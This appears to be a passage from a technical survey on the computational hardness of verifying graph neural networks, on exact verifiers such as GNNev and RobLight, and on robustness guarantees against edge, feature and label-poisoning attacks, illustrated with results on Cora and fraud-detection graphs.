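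A good verifier can skip most of these graphs, but probably not in every case. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) support this in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* with a proof that uses a network of only two layers. In a small example, four nodes with the features 3, 5, 8 and −11 link to the node being classified. The network uses the absolute value of their sum as the score for class 2, while class 1 always scores 0.5. The sum is 5, so the network predicts class 2. An attacker who may delete up to three links can remove the one from the node with feature 5, which changes the sum to 3 + 8 − 11 = 0 and the prediction to class 1.

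If the last feature were −12, no attack would work, because no selection from 3, 5 and 8 adds up to 12. Verifying this network therefore means deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given target, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every list, and such a method would also give a fast method for every other problem in the class NP. Finding an attack on a GNN is therefore NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete, where coNP is the corresponding class for proofs that no solution exists.

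The proof relies on a budget that grows with the number of links. If the budget stays at five, doubling the number of changeable links from 100 to 200 multiplies the number of possible graphs by about 33, so the number grows steeply but not exponentially. The proof also relies on features with many digits, because subset sum is easy when the numbers are small.

### Checking every graph

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops and gives the right answer. Computer scientists classify decidable problems by the time or memory they require as the input grows. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows polynomially, although it may take exponentially long. NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, so even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class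 and is at least as hard as everything else in it. No method can solve a NEXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time on every input. Most researchers believe the same of PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that some verification problems are undecidable for networks that give one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule, when the graphs can be any size. The proof uses a puzzle that the logician Emil Post introduced in 1946. Each tile has a word on the top and a word on the bottom, and the player can use it any number of times.

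| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The aim is to lay the tiles in a line so that the top and bottom rows read the same. Here the order 1, 3, 1, 2 works, since both rows then read "aabbaaabb". A search will eventually find a solution if there is one, but no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

For any set of tiles, Sälzer and Lange construct a GNN that outputs 0 only if its input graph encodes a solution. One chain of nodes in such a graph represents the top row of letters, and another represents the bottom row. Links between the chains show where each tile begins. The network assigns each node an error, which is 0 if the node's surroundings follow the rules and positive if they don't. It then adds up the errors, which cannot cancel because none is negative. An algorithm that could always determine whether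 a GNN outputs 0 on some graph would therefore solve Post's puzzle for every set of tiles, which is impossible.

Graph neural networks (GNNs) that classify single nodes are easier to verify if the number of links per node is limited. A GNN with four layers uses only nodes within four steps of the one being classified. If no node has more than three links, a verifier only has to consider trees with at most 1 + 3 + 6 + 12 + 24 = 46 nodes. Such trees have finitely many shapes. For each shape, the GNN works like an ordinary neural network with fixed connections, and existing methods can decide whether any combination of features leads to a forbidden output. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is decidable, although their procedure would be slow. With ten links per node, a tree can have 8,201 nodes, and accounts on social platforms often have hundreds of links.

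For the same reason, a check within a budget is always decidable. There are only finitely many sets of links to consider, even if an attacker can also change features by any amount within a fixed range.

### How the design of the network matters

How hard it is to check every graph depends on three aspects of a network's design. The first is whether a layer adds up only the values of a node's neighbours or also uses a global readout, which is a sum over all nodes in the graph. The second is whether the activation function is an ordinary ReLU or a truncated one, which also replaces numbers above 1 with 1. The third is how the network stores numbers. Theorists often assume exact fractions, but real networks are quantized, meaning they store each number in a fixed number of bits, such as 32.

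Each row of the table is about deciding whether there is a graph that makes the network give a particular answer. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) studies networks with exact fractions. Sälzer and colleagues analysed quantized networks without a global readout, and *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) analyses those with one. *Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation Is NEXPTIME-Hard* (Sälzer, 2026) surveys these results and adds the last two rows.

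| Numbers | What a layer adds up | Activation | Graphs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Neighbours | ReLU | Features from a finite set | Undecidable |
| Exact | Neighbours | Truncated ReLU | Features from a finite set | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact | Neighbours and all nodes, in the same layer | Truncated ReLU | Features from a finite set | Undecidable |
| Exact | Neighbours and all nodes, in separate layers | Truncated ReLU | Features from a finite set | Decidable |
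| Quantized | Neighbours | Any common function | Quantized features | PSPACE-complete |
| Quantized | Neighbours and all nodes | Any common function | Quantized features | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Exact | Neighbours | Truncated ReLU | At most three links per node, any fractions as features | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Exact | Neighbours | Truncated ReLU | At most three links per node, features from a finite set | In PSPACE |

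The results for quantized networks are for graphs with one-way links, and the others are for graphs with two-way links.

Truncation helps because, when the features come from a finite set, each layer can produce only finitely many different values, whereas an ordinary ReLU can produce infinitely many. Quantization also limits the number of values, so the problem is decidable even with an ordinary ReLU. The verifier can then search for a counterexample one branch of neighbours at a time, which keeps memory use low. A global readout makes this harder because each branch then depends on the rest of the graph. Chernobrovkin and colleagues show that the problem becomes NP-complete if the number of nodes is bounded, but a rule that holds on graphs within that bound may fail on larger ones.

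### A long computation in a graph with few links

Limiting the number of links makes a verifier's task finite but still hard, as Sälzer's result shows. The proof turns any problem in NEXPTIME into the question of whether a certain GNN outputs 1 for some graph. The OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra proposed the idea.

Every NEXPTIME problem has a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, that can solve it in exponentially many steps if it makes the right guesses. Sälzer's network accepts a graph only if the graph contains a complete record of a successful run. For a run of eight steps, the record is a tree of 15 nodes. The top node stores the machine's state at the beginning and end of the run. Its two children store the same information for the first and second halves, and so on down to eight nodes that each store a single step. Every node has at most three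 links, one to its parent and two to its children.

The state includes everything on the tape, which may be exponentially long, but a single fraction can hold it. If the tape to one side of the machine's head reads 3, 1, 4, the number 0.314 can represent it. Adding a 2 at the front gives (2 + 0.314)/10 = 0.2314, and removing the 3 gives 10 × 0.314 − 3 = 0.14. These are simple linear operations, so one layer of a GNN can check whether a step follows the machine's rules. (The actual encoding differs slightly in order to represent blank spaces.)

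The first layer checks each node together with its neighbours. For example, the first half of a run must end in the state where the second half begins. If anything is wrong, the node gets a positive error, and each later layer passes errors one step further. A run of about a billion steps needs a tree with 30 levels below the top, so a network with slightly more than 30 layers can bring every error to the top node. The network accepts the graph only if the total error there is zero. The smallest graph accepted by such a small network may be enormous.

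The construction works only if features can have as many digits as the tape has symbols. If features come from a finite set, the problem is in PSPACE (last row of the table). The hardness therefore comes largely from assuming unlimited precision, which no real system has.

### What current verifiers can do

Practical tools solve the narrower problem of checking a prediction on one graph. *GNNev*, the verifier from *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, encodes the network and the attack as a system of constraints. Each link that the attacker could change has a yes-or-no variable for whether it is changed, and other variables represent the values in each layer. A commercial solver then searches for an allowed attack that gives another class at least as high a score as the predicted one. If there is none, the prediction is safe.

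GNNev first calculates the range of possible values at each node. For example, if a node adds up the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from five neighbours, and the attacker can delete two links, the sum cannot fall below 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The solver starts with the last layer alone and lets its inputs vary freely within their ranges. If this easier problem has no solution, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and tries again.

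These ranges widen quickly with depth. For networks that sum neighbours' values on Cora, the average width was 0.6 after one layer, 7.5 after two and 92 after three, even with only one change allowed. On the much larger Yelp graph, it grew from 1.8 to 712. Wide ranges give the solver little information, which helps explain why deep networks are hard to verify exactly.

RobLight, the tool that Lu and colleagues built, does without a general solver. It starts by treating every changeable link as undecided and then repeats three steps:

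1. Classify the graph that differs least from the original, given the decisions so far. If the prediction changes, this is an attack.
2. Calculate the range of possible scores for each class. If no other class can overtake the predicted one, no attack exists in this branch.
3. If neither step settles the matter, pick an undecided link and examine separately the case in which it is present and the case in which it is absent.

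RobLight also saves intermediate values, so it doesn't have to recalculate the whole graph when one link changes. Lu and colleagues compared it with GNNev on networks with four layers and 32 values per node in each hidden layer. The networks combined neighbours' values by taking their sum, maximum or mean. Attackers could only delete links, with budgets of one, two, five and ten. Each check had a limit of 300 seconds, and the average times cover only the checks that a tool finished.

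| Dataset and method of combining | Checks | GNNev finished | Average time | RobLight finished | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 10,832 | 8,122 | 23.3 s | 10,826 | 0.22 s |
| Cora, maximum | 10,832 | 7,092 | 93.6 s | 10,813 | 0.36 s |
| Cora, mean | 10,832 | 7,473 | 24.0 s | 10,832 | 0.11 s |
| CiteSeer, sum | 13,248 | 12,367 | 15.2 s | 13,228 | 0.13 s |
| CiteSeer, maximum | 13,248 | 11,020 | 71.4 s | 13,206 | 0.26 s |

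RobLight can also find the exact number of deletions that a prediction withstands. With sum aggregation on Cora, deleting a single link could flip 580 of 2,708 predictions (21%). No set of deletions could flip another 1,447 (53%), and 17 checks ran out of time. Robustness to deletions is a modest result, however, since a paper with no incoming links has none to lose.

These results benefit from small neighbourhoods. In this version of Cora, links run in one direction and a paper has two incoming links on average. If every paper had exactly two, there would be 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 links within four steps of a paper. RobLight slows the exponential growth in search steps but does not remove it. In tests with sums and a budget of ten, it needed about $2^{0.29(m+1)}$ search steps for $m$ changeable links, at roughly five microseconds each. That is about 500 search steps for 30 links, but 660 million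 for 100 links, which would take almost an hour.

Robustness to added links is harder to verify because a graph has far more missing links than existing ones. When GNNev's developers tested additions on graphs such as Cora, they let the attacker choose from only one randomly selected missing link per node, whereas a fraudster on a real platform could try to befriend almost anyone. Even with this restriction, 152 checks on CiteSeer with a budget of ten did not finish for networks that take the maximum.

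The developers also tested GNNev on two fraud detection graphs, Amazon with 11,944 nodes and Yelp with 45,954. They checked 1,000 nodes from each graph, choosing only nodes with between 2 and 200 other nodes within three steps. The average node in the Amazon graph has 29 incoming links, so this selection leaves out many well-connected accounts. They still found that an attacker could flip 29.1% of the predictions of a network that averages neighbours' values, just by changing the length of a username.

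Graph classification is harder to verify because every node affects the result. On ENZYMES, a set of 600 protein graphs averaging 33 nodes, GNNev checked whether deleting links could change the prediction to one particular other class. It finished all 600 checks with a budget of one, 152 with a budget of five and 544 with a budget of 50. The number rose again because attacks are easy to find when the budget is large, and only two of those 544 graphs were safe.

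With a limit of 600 seconds and budgets of up to five additions or deletions, RobLight finished 3,385 of 3,600 checks of the same kind on ENZYMES, while an older verifier, SCIP-MPNN, finished 672. But RobLight cannot handle changes to features and does not produce a proof that another program could check. Lu and colleagues say the size of network that exact verifiers can handle is still extremely limited, and they know of no tool with published results beyond four layers and 32 values per node.

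### What the hardness results rule out

The hardness results apply to methods that must give a definite, correct answer for every network and input in the class considered. A smoothing certificate avoids this limit because it can leave a safe prediction uncertified. A verifier can also be fast on cases that occur in practice, as RobLight is on most of Cora, and still take exponentially long on others.

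Undecidability means that no single algorithm works for every network, but proofs about individual networks, such as those that ignore links, are still possible. Sälzer also notes that the problem is decidable for a class of monotonic networks, whose outputs never fall when features or links are added.

In the worst case, an attacker who wants to be certain of finding an attack whenever one exists has to solve the same NP-complete problem as the defender. In practice, the attacker needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to rule out every attack.

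### Whether verifiable networks are less accurate

Choosing a network because it can be verified exactly could reduce accuracy. Chernobrovkin and colleagues tested this for quantized networks, which they trained in the usual way before rounding the weights to eight bits. They evaluated 9,000 networks on artificial graphs and 80 on a graph of interacting proteins. Rounding generally changed accuracy by no more than 1% in either direction. On the protein data, accuracy changed little with as few as six bits but fell markedly with five or fewer.

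Moderate quantization therefore barely reduces accuracy, but it also does little to make verification practical. Networks that use standard 32-bit numbers already count as quantized under the theorems, and checking them on all graphs is still PSPACE-complete or NEXPTIME-complete.

The choice of how a network combines neighbours' values may involve a small trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the GNNev experiments, networks that take the mean were the most accurate on all four graphs with labelled nodes, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, but were clearly less robust to deletions on three of the four. Lu and colleagues' deeper networks do not show this pattern. On Cora, 1,422 predictions withstood all deletions with the mean and 1,447 with the sum. On CiteSeer, the mean did slightly better than the sum, with 2,418 against 2,388.

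The limit on network size could matter more. It is no obstacle on Cora, where Kipf and Welling's standard network has only two layers, but larger graphs may need larger networks. None of these studies compares the best network that a verifier can handle with the best unrestricted network on the same task, so they do not show whether making a network verifiable reduces its accuracy.

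## Whether robustness needs more labels and more edges

Robustness may also require more data, either extra labels or a denser graph. When data points are not linked, learning a robust classifier can provably take many more examples than learning an accurate one. No general result of this kind is known for GNNs, and graphs usually contain many unlabelled nodes, which may partly substitute for labels.

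### One example for accuracy, several for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) considers items with $d$ features and two equally common labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An item's features come from a normal distribution with mean $y\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which is proportional to $d^{1/4}$. The learner does not know the vector $\theta$, which has length $\sqrt d$. One way to learn is to multiply each training item by its label, average the results to get a vector $w$, and label a new item $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$.

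For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, each entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma = 5$. A single feature then points to the right label only 58% of the time. The attacker may shift every feature of a new item by up to 0.25, a twentieth of $\sigma$. The averaging rule then has roughly the following accuracy.

| Labelled examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
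| 1 | 99.99% | 47% |
| 2 | over 99.99% | 92% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 99.4% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With one example, $w$ is mostly noise. This hardly matters on unaltered items, where the errors in 10,000 features largely cancel. But the attacker shifts each feature in whichever direction lowers the score, so the errors add up. This lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute entries of $w$, and more examples reduce the drop by averaging out the noise.

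Schmidt and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for robustness to shifts of up to $\varepsilon$. They also prove that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of almost one half. If the number of features $d$ grows a hundredfold, robustness therefore requires roughly ten times as many examples, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

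Unlike in the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, robustness here requires more data but no sacrifice of accuracy, because a classifier given $\theta$ would be almost perfect with or without the attack.

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the gap also depends on the type of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either 1 or −1. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. Rounding would also undo small shifts in the yes-or-no word features of many citation networks, but not an attack on edges, which turns a 0 into a 1.

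### Extra examples without extra labels

The learner in the example can build a robust classifier from five items with only one label. After training on one labelled item, it labels unaltered items with 99.99% accuracy, so it can label the other four itself and average all five, provided that nobody has tampered with those four.

Graphs offer plenty of unlabelled nodes. In Kipf and Welling's version of Cora, 140 papers have labels for training and 2,568 do not. A graph without edges is a collection of separate items, so the lower bound applies to it if every node in the training data has a label. The bound does not cover a learner that also uses unlabelled nodes and the edges between nodes.

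### Upper bounds for attacked networks

Theory about GNNs has mostly produced upper bounds on the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, prove one for GCNs that classify whole graphs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \;\le\; \hat R_\gamma + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\, l^2\, h\log(lh)\,\Phi + \log(ml/\delta)}{\gamma^2 m}}\right), \qquad \Phi = (s_1 s_2 \cdots s_l)^2\left(\frac{q_1}{s_1^2} + \dots + \frac{q_l}{s_l^2}\right).$$

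- $R$ is the probability that an attack makes the network misclassify a new graph.
- $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training graphs on which an attack can reduce the margin to $\gamma$ or less.
- $m$ is the number of training graphs, which must be independent of one another.
- $B$ is the largest allowed norm of a graph's feature table, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm of the attacker's change to it.
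- $l$ is the number of layers, and $h$ is the largest number of values per node in any layer.
- $s_i$ is the norm of layer $i$'s weight matrix, and $q_i$ is the sum of its squared entries.

The proof adds random noise to the trained weights and calculates how much noise the margins can withstand. The attack budget enters through $B + \varepsilon$. Keeping the main term as small as it would be without an attack requires 21% more graphs if $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $B$, and four times as many if $\varepsilon$ equals $B$. Depth enters through $l^2$ and through the product of the norms, which grows exponentially with depth if the norms exceed 1.

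The second term does not depend on the number of links per node, because the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix never has a norm above 1. For the same reason, the attacker can rewire the graph completely without changing this term. The rewiring can still do great damage, which appears in $\hat R_\gamma$, the error on attacked training graphs.

The bound is far too loose to indicate how much data a network needs. For a two-layer network with at most 16 values per node, a margin of 1, $B + \varepsilon = 1$, and weight matrices of norm 1 with the smallest possible $\Phi$, the constants from the proof give a second term that falls below 100% only after about 540,000 training graphs. ENZYMES, a set of protein graphs used to test verifiers, contains only 600 graphs.

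*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* replaces the factor $h\log(lh)$ with the number of classes. For the same network and six classes, this reduces the factor from 55 to 6. However, one step of the argument assumes that the output changes in exact proportion to the change in the weights. This is only approximately true, because the layers' weights multiply one another, so the smaller factor still needs a complete proof. The bound also does not depend on which edges the attacker changes.

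### Labels, degree and depth in a single graph

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification*, study a setting closer to fake account detection, with one graph of $n$ nodes, of which a random $m$ have labels. The attacker may change features but not edges. Their bound on the gap contains the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{m(n-m)}},$$

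which is 0.12 for Cora with 140 labels and 0.07 with 560. It multiplies a sum of two terms, one for the original features and one for the attack, so extra labels shrink both.

The number of links affects this bound through a factor equal to the largest row sum of the matrix that the network uses to combine neighbours' values, raised to the power of the number of layers. For a two-layer network whose nodes have between 1 and 100 links, this factor is $101^2$, or about 10,000, if the network simply adds neighbours' values. It is at most 100 with the GCN's normalisation, and 1 if the network averages the neighbours' values.

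*Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on features and on edges. It bounds how much the trained network can change when one training example changes. The bound is proportional to $\varepsilon + 1/n$, where $n is now the number of labelled examples, and it grows exponentially with depth. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, going from 100 to 10,000 labels reduces this sum only from 0.02 to 0.0101. For edge attacks on a normalised network, the bound is lower if every node has many links.

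More labels therefore shrink the attack's contribution in one bound and leave it unchanged in the other. Both bounds can be correct because each only limits the gap from above, so neither proves that robust learning needs more labels than ordinary learning. Proving this would require a lower bound like the one by Schmidt and colleagues, which shows that every learner fails with too little data.

In experiments, Wen and colleagues also varied the share of labelled nodes. When the share was very small or very large, there was a large gap between accuracy on attacked training nodes and accuracy on attacked test nodes. The gap also shrinks when a network does worse on its training nodes, so this result does not show how many labels robustness needs.

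### Outvoting false labels

Robustness needs more labels if the attacker can falsify them. Suppose a network has two clearly separate communities, one of fake accounts and one of real accounts, and only the labels reveal which is which. Without an attacker, one label is enough to classify every account.

If the attacker can flip up to $r$ labels, $2r$ labels are not enough, because the attacker can flip half of them. The result is the same as if the communities had the opposite identities and the attacker had flipped the other half, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart. With $2r + 1$ labels, the majority is always right. Tolerating ten false labels therefore takes 21 labels instead of one, however many unlabelled accounts there are.

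*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a more general limit. If the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples for an accurate prediction, no defence with $N$ examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned ones. In the example, $n$ is 1 and the limit is just under $N/2$. If the conjecture is true, a defender can tolerate more false labels by collecting more labels or by finding a learner that needs fewer.

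Partition voting comes close to this limit in principle. If the defender divides the $N$ labels into $N/n$ parts and trains a network on each, a unanimous vote withstands almost $N/(2n)$ false labels.

### Too little data to divide

Splitting CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts still leaves 50 images in each, and partition voting reaches a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels. Gosch and colleagues report this figure in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* and show that the method fails on ordinary graph datasets.

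Cora-ML has 2,810 papers in seven classes. If 40% of them have labels and the defender makes 281 parts, each part has four labels on average, too few to cover every class. In the main experiments, 30% of the papers, or 843, have labels. The table shows a GCN's results when the defender divides only the labels and gives every part the whole graph.

| Parts | Labels per part | Most flips a guarantee can cover | Clean accuracy |
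|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 843 | 0 | 78.8% |
| 80 | about 10 | 40 | close to 40% |
| 100 | about 8 | 50 | just over 20% |

Splitting the graph also leaves few edges in each part. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so each of 50 parts gets about 160, and most papers in a part have none. With more than about 30 parts, the vote is less accurate than a single network that ignores edges. PGNNCert, an earlier partition-voting certificate against poisoning, also did worse than such a network on every dataset where Gosch and colleagues compared them.

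### Pseudo-labels and synthetic edges

Their remedy is self-training, which earlier sections described as a common addition to adversarial training. Here each part generates its own extra data. Against false labels, this takes three steps:

1. Spread the part's few labels along the graph's edges by label propagation, and give pseudo-labels to the 50 highest-scoring nodes of each class.
2. Train a GNN on the real labels and pseudo-labels, and add its 50 most confident predictions for each class.
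3. Train the part's final GNN on everything collected so far.

With seven classes, pseudo-labelling can turn about ten real labels into several hundred labels. Label propagation comes first because it needs no training, whereas a GNN learns poorly from ten labels. The number of pseudo-labels is a compromise because ten per class were too few to train the next network well, and 600 or more included too many mistakes.

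A false label can produce many false pseudo-labels, but only within its own part, so it still affects at most one vote and the usual guarantee holds.

To protect against false edges, the defender divides the graph's edges into parts. For each part, the defender trains a GNN, adds synthetic edges between nodes that the GNN confidently places in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the denser graph.

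On Cora-ML, clean accuracy rose to about 80% with divided labels and about 76% with divided edges, but was about 67% when the defender divided both. Compared with a single GCN, which has 78.8%, accuracy is about 1 point higher with divided labels and 3 points lower with divided edges. The loss is larger compared with APPNP, which gives each distance a fixed weight and reaches 85.1% without any division. Accuracy is then about 5 points lower with divided labels and 9 points lower with divided edges. The single networks also had no self-training, so the true loss may be higher.

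The result for edges has another weakness. With the default 800 parts, each part of Cora-ML has about ten real links. Nearly all the edges its final GNN uses are therefore synthetic, and the defender derived them mainly from features and labels. The vote is about two points more accurate than a plain network that ignores edges (74.0%). A stricter comparison would be with a single network given only synthetic links, because no change to the real links could affect that network either.

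Protecting against false labels and false edges together needs even more data. On the smaller graphs, dividing both labels and edges allows only about ten parts, and the guarantee barely covers one false label or edge.

The repair also adds training time. Training one part for label protection on Cora-ML took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 2.3 seconds without the extra steps, so training 80 parts one after another takes about eight and a half minutes. For edge protection, 800 parts at 1.9 seconds each take 25 minutes if the defender adds as many synthetic edges as the graph has real ones, though the method often adds many more. The same calculation for OGB-arXiv gives 15 hours. Label protection scales to graphs of that size, but Gosch and colleagues conclude that edge protection does not.

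Both kinds of repair assume that linked nodes usually belong to the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, the repairs began to help when 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and they worked well when more than 70% did. In the Cora dataset, the figure is 81%. A fraudster who befriends many real accounts weakens this pattern, so label propagation may give the fake account the pseudo-label "real".

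### Exact answers for false labels

Partition voting assumes that a single false label can change a part's vote. An exact certificate instead calculates how many label flips a particular network withstands. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) does this for extremely wide GNNs. With a suitable training loss, such a network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier whose trained state satisfies a known set of equations. The paper combines these equations with the attacker's choices in one optimisation problem, so a solver can search over flips without retraining the network for each combination.

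The problem has three yes-or-no variables per label, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially. Most of the experiments used ten labels per class. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labels, one flip reduced certified accuracy to 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE (another common GNN) and 22.7% for a network that ignores edges. With four flips, the method could certify no prediction if the attacker could choose different flips for each node. If the attacker had to use the same flips against all the test nodes, more than 40% of predictions were safe for the GNNs compared.

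More edges can help when only the labels are under attack. On artificial graphs, a GCN's predictions withstood small and moderate numbers of flipped labels better when the graph had more edges, or a larger share of edges within classes. With larger numbers of flipped labels, the effect reversed.

Gosch and colleagues compared self-training with this exact method on two-class Cora-ML. With 5% of labels flipped, certified accuracy was 66.5% for partition voting and 68.7% for the exact method. With 10% flipped, it was 36.2% and 32.6%. Partition voting's results at 5% varied by 17.8 points between runs, so neither method is clearly better there. Partition voting works with any GNN and with far more labels than the exact method, which is limited to roughly 100 to 200.

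*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) removed much of the computation. One version uses a regression loss. A very wide network's prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights do not depend on those labels. Suppose four labels contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 towards the predicted class, a total of 1.3. Flipping a label reverses its contribution. Flipping the largest leaves 0.3, and flipping the next as well gives −0.5, so changing the prediction takes two flips.

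They also used such results to improve partition voting. Suppose ten parts vote 8 to 2 and the winner keeps ties. The attacker then has to change four votes. If a single flip could be enough to change a vote, the guarantee covers three flips. If changing each network's vote takes 30 flips, the attacker needs 120, and the guarantee covers 119. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this information withstood up to 26.5% more flips in the median than 1,000 parts without it.

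Strong guarantees therefore do not always require many small parts, which is promising for graphs with few labels. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested images rather than graphs, and Gosch and colleagues note that the faster calculation lowers clean accuracy somewhat. For poisoned features, *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives a related certificate, also for very wide GNNs.

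### How many genuine edges a node needs

A node's edges can contribute to a robustness guarantee only if the attacker can't delete all of them. In the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), where a false edge cancels the evidence from a genuine one, a node needs about one more genuine edge for each additional false edge it must withstand. But if the attacker's budget is a fixed percentage of the node's edges, adding edges also lets the attacker make more changes.

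Partition voting needs at least 20 parts to withstand ten changes, so a node needs at least 20 links to average one per part. That is more than three times as many links as the average paper in Cora-ML has.

### Deciding between labels and unlabelled nodes

Self-training on Cora-ML shows that unlabelled nodes can replace many labels when features and edges are reliable, but a majority of correct labels is still needed to counter false ones. It remains unclear whether robustness to attacks on an already trained network requires any extra labels.

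An experiment on the CSBM could measure whether robustness needs more labels, because the best possible accuracy is known there, both without an attack and when the attacker can replace all of a new node's edges. Researchers could train ordinary and robust networks with 5, 10, 20 and more labels per class, test them with adaptive attacks, and count the labels each network needs to come within two percentage points of the best possible accuracy. Repeating the experiment without the unlabelled nodes would show how many labels those nodes replace.

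A proof that robustness requires extra labels would have to cover every learner that can use the unlabelled nodes and their links. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues cannot provide such a proof when unaltered, unlabelled examples are plentiful, because a single label can then be enough for robustness.
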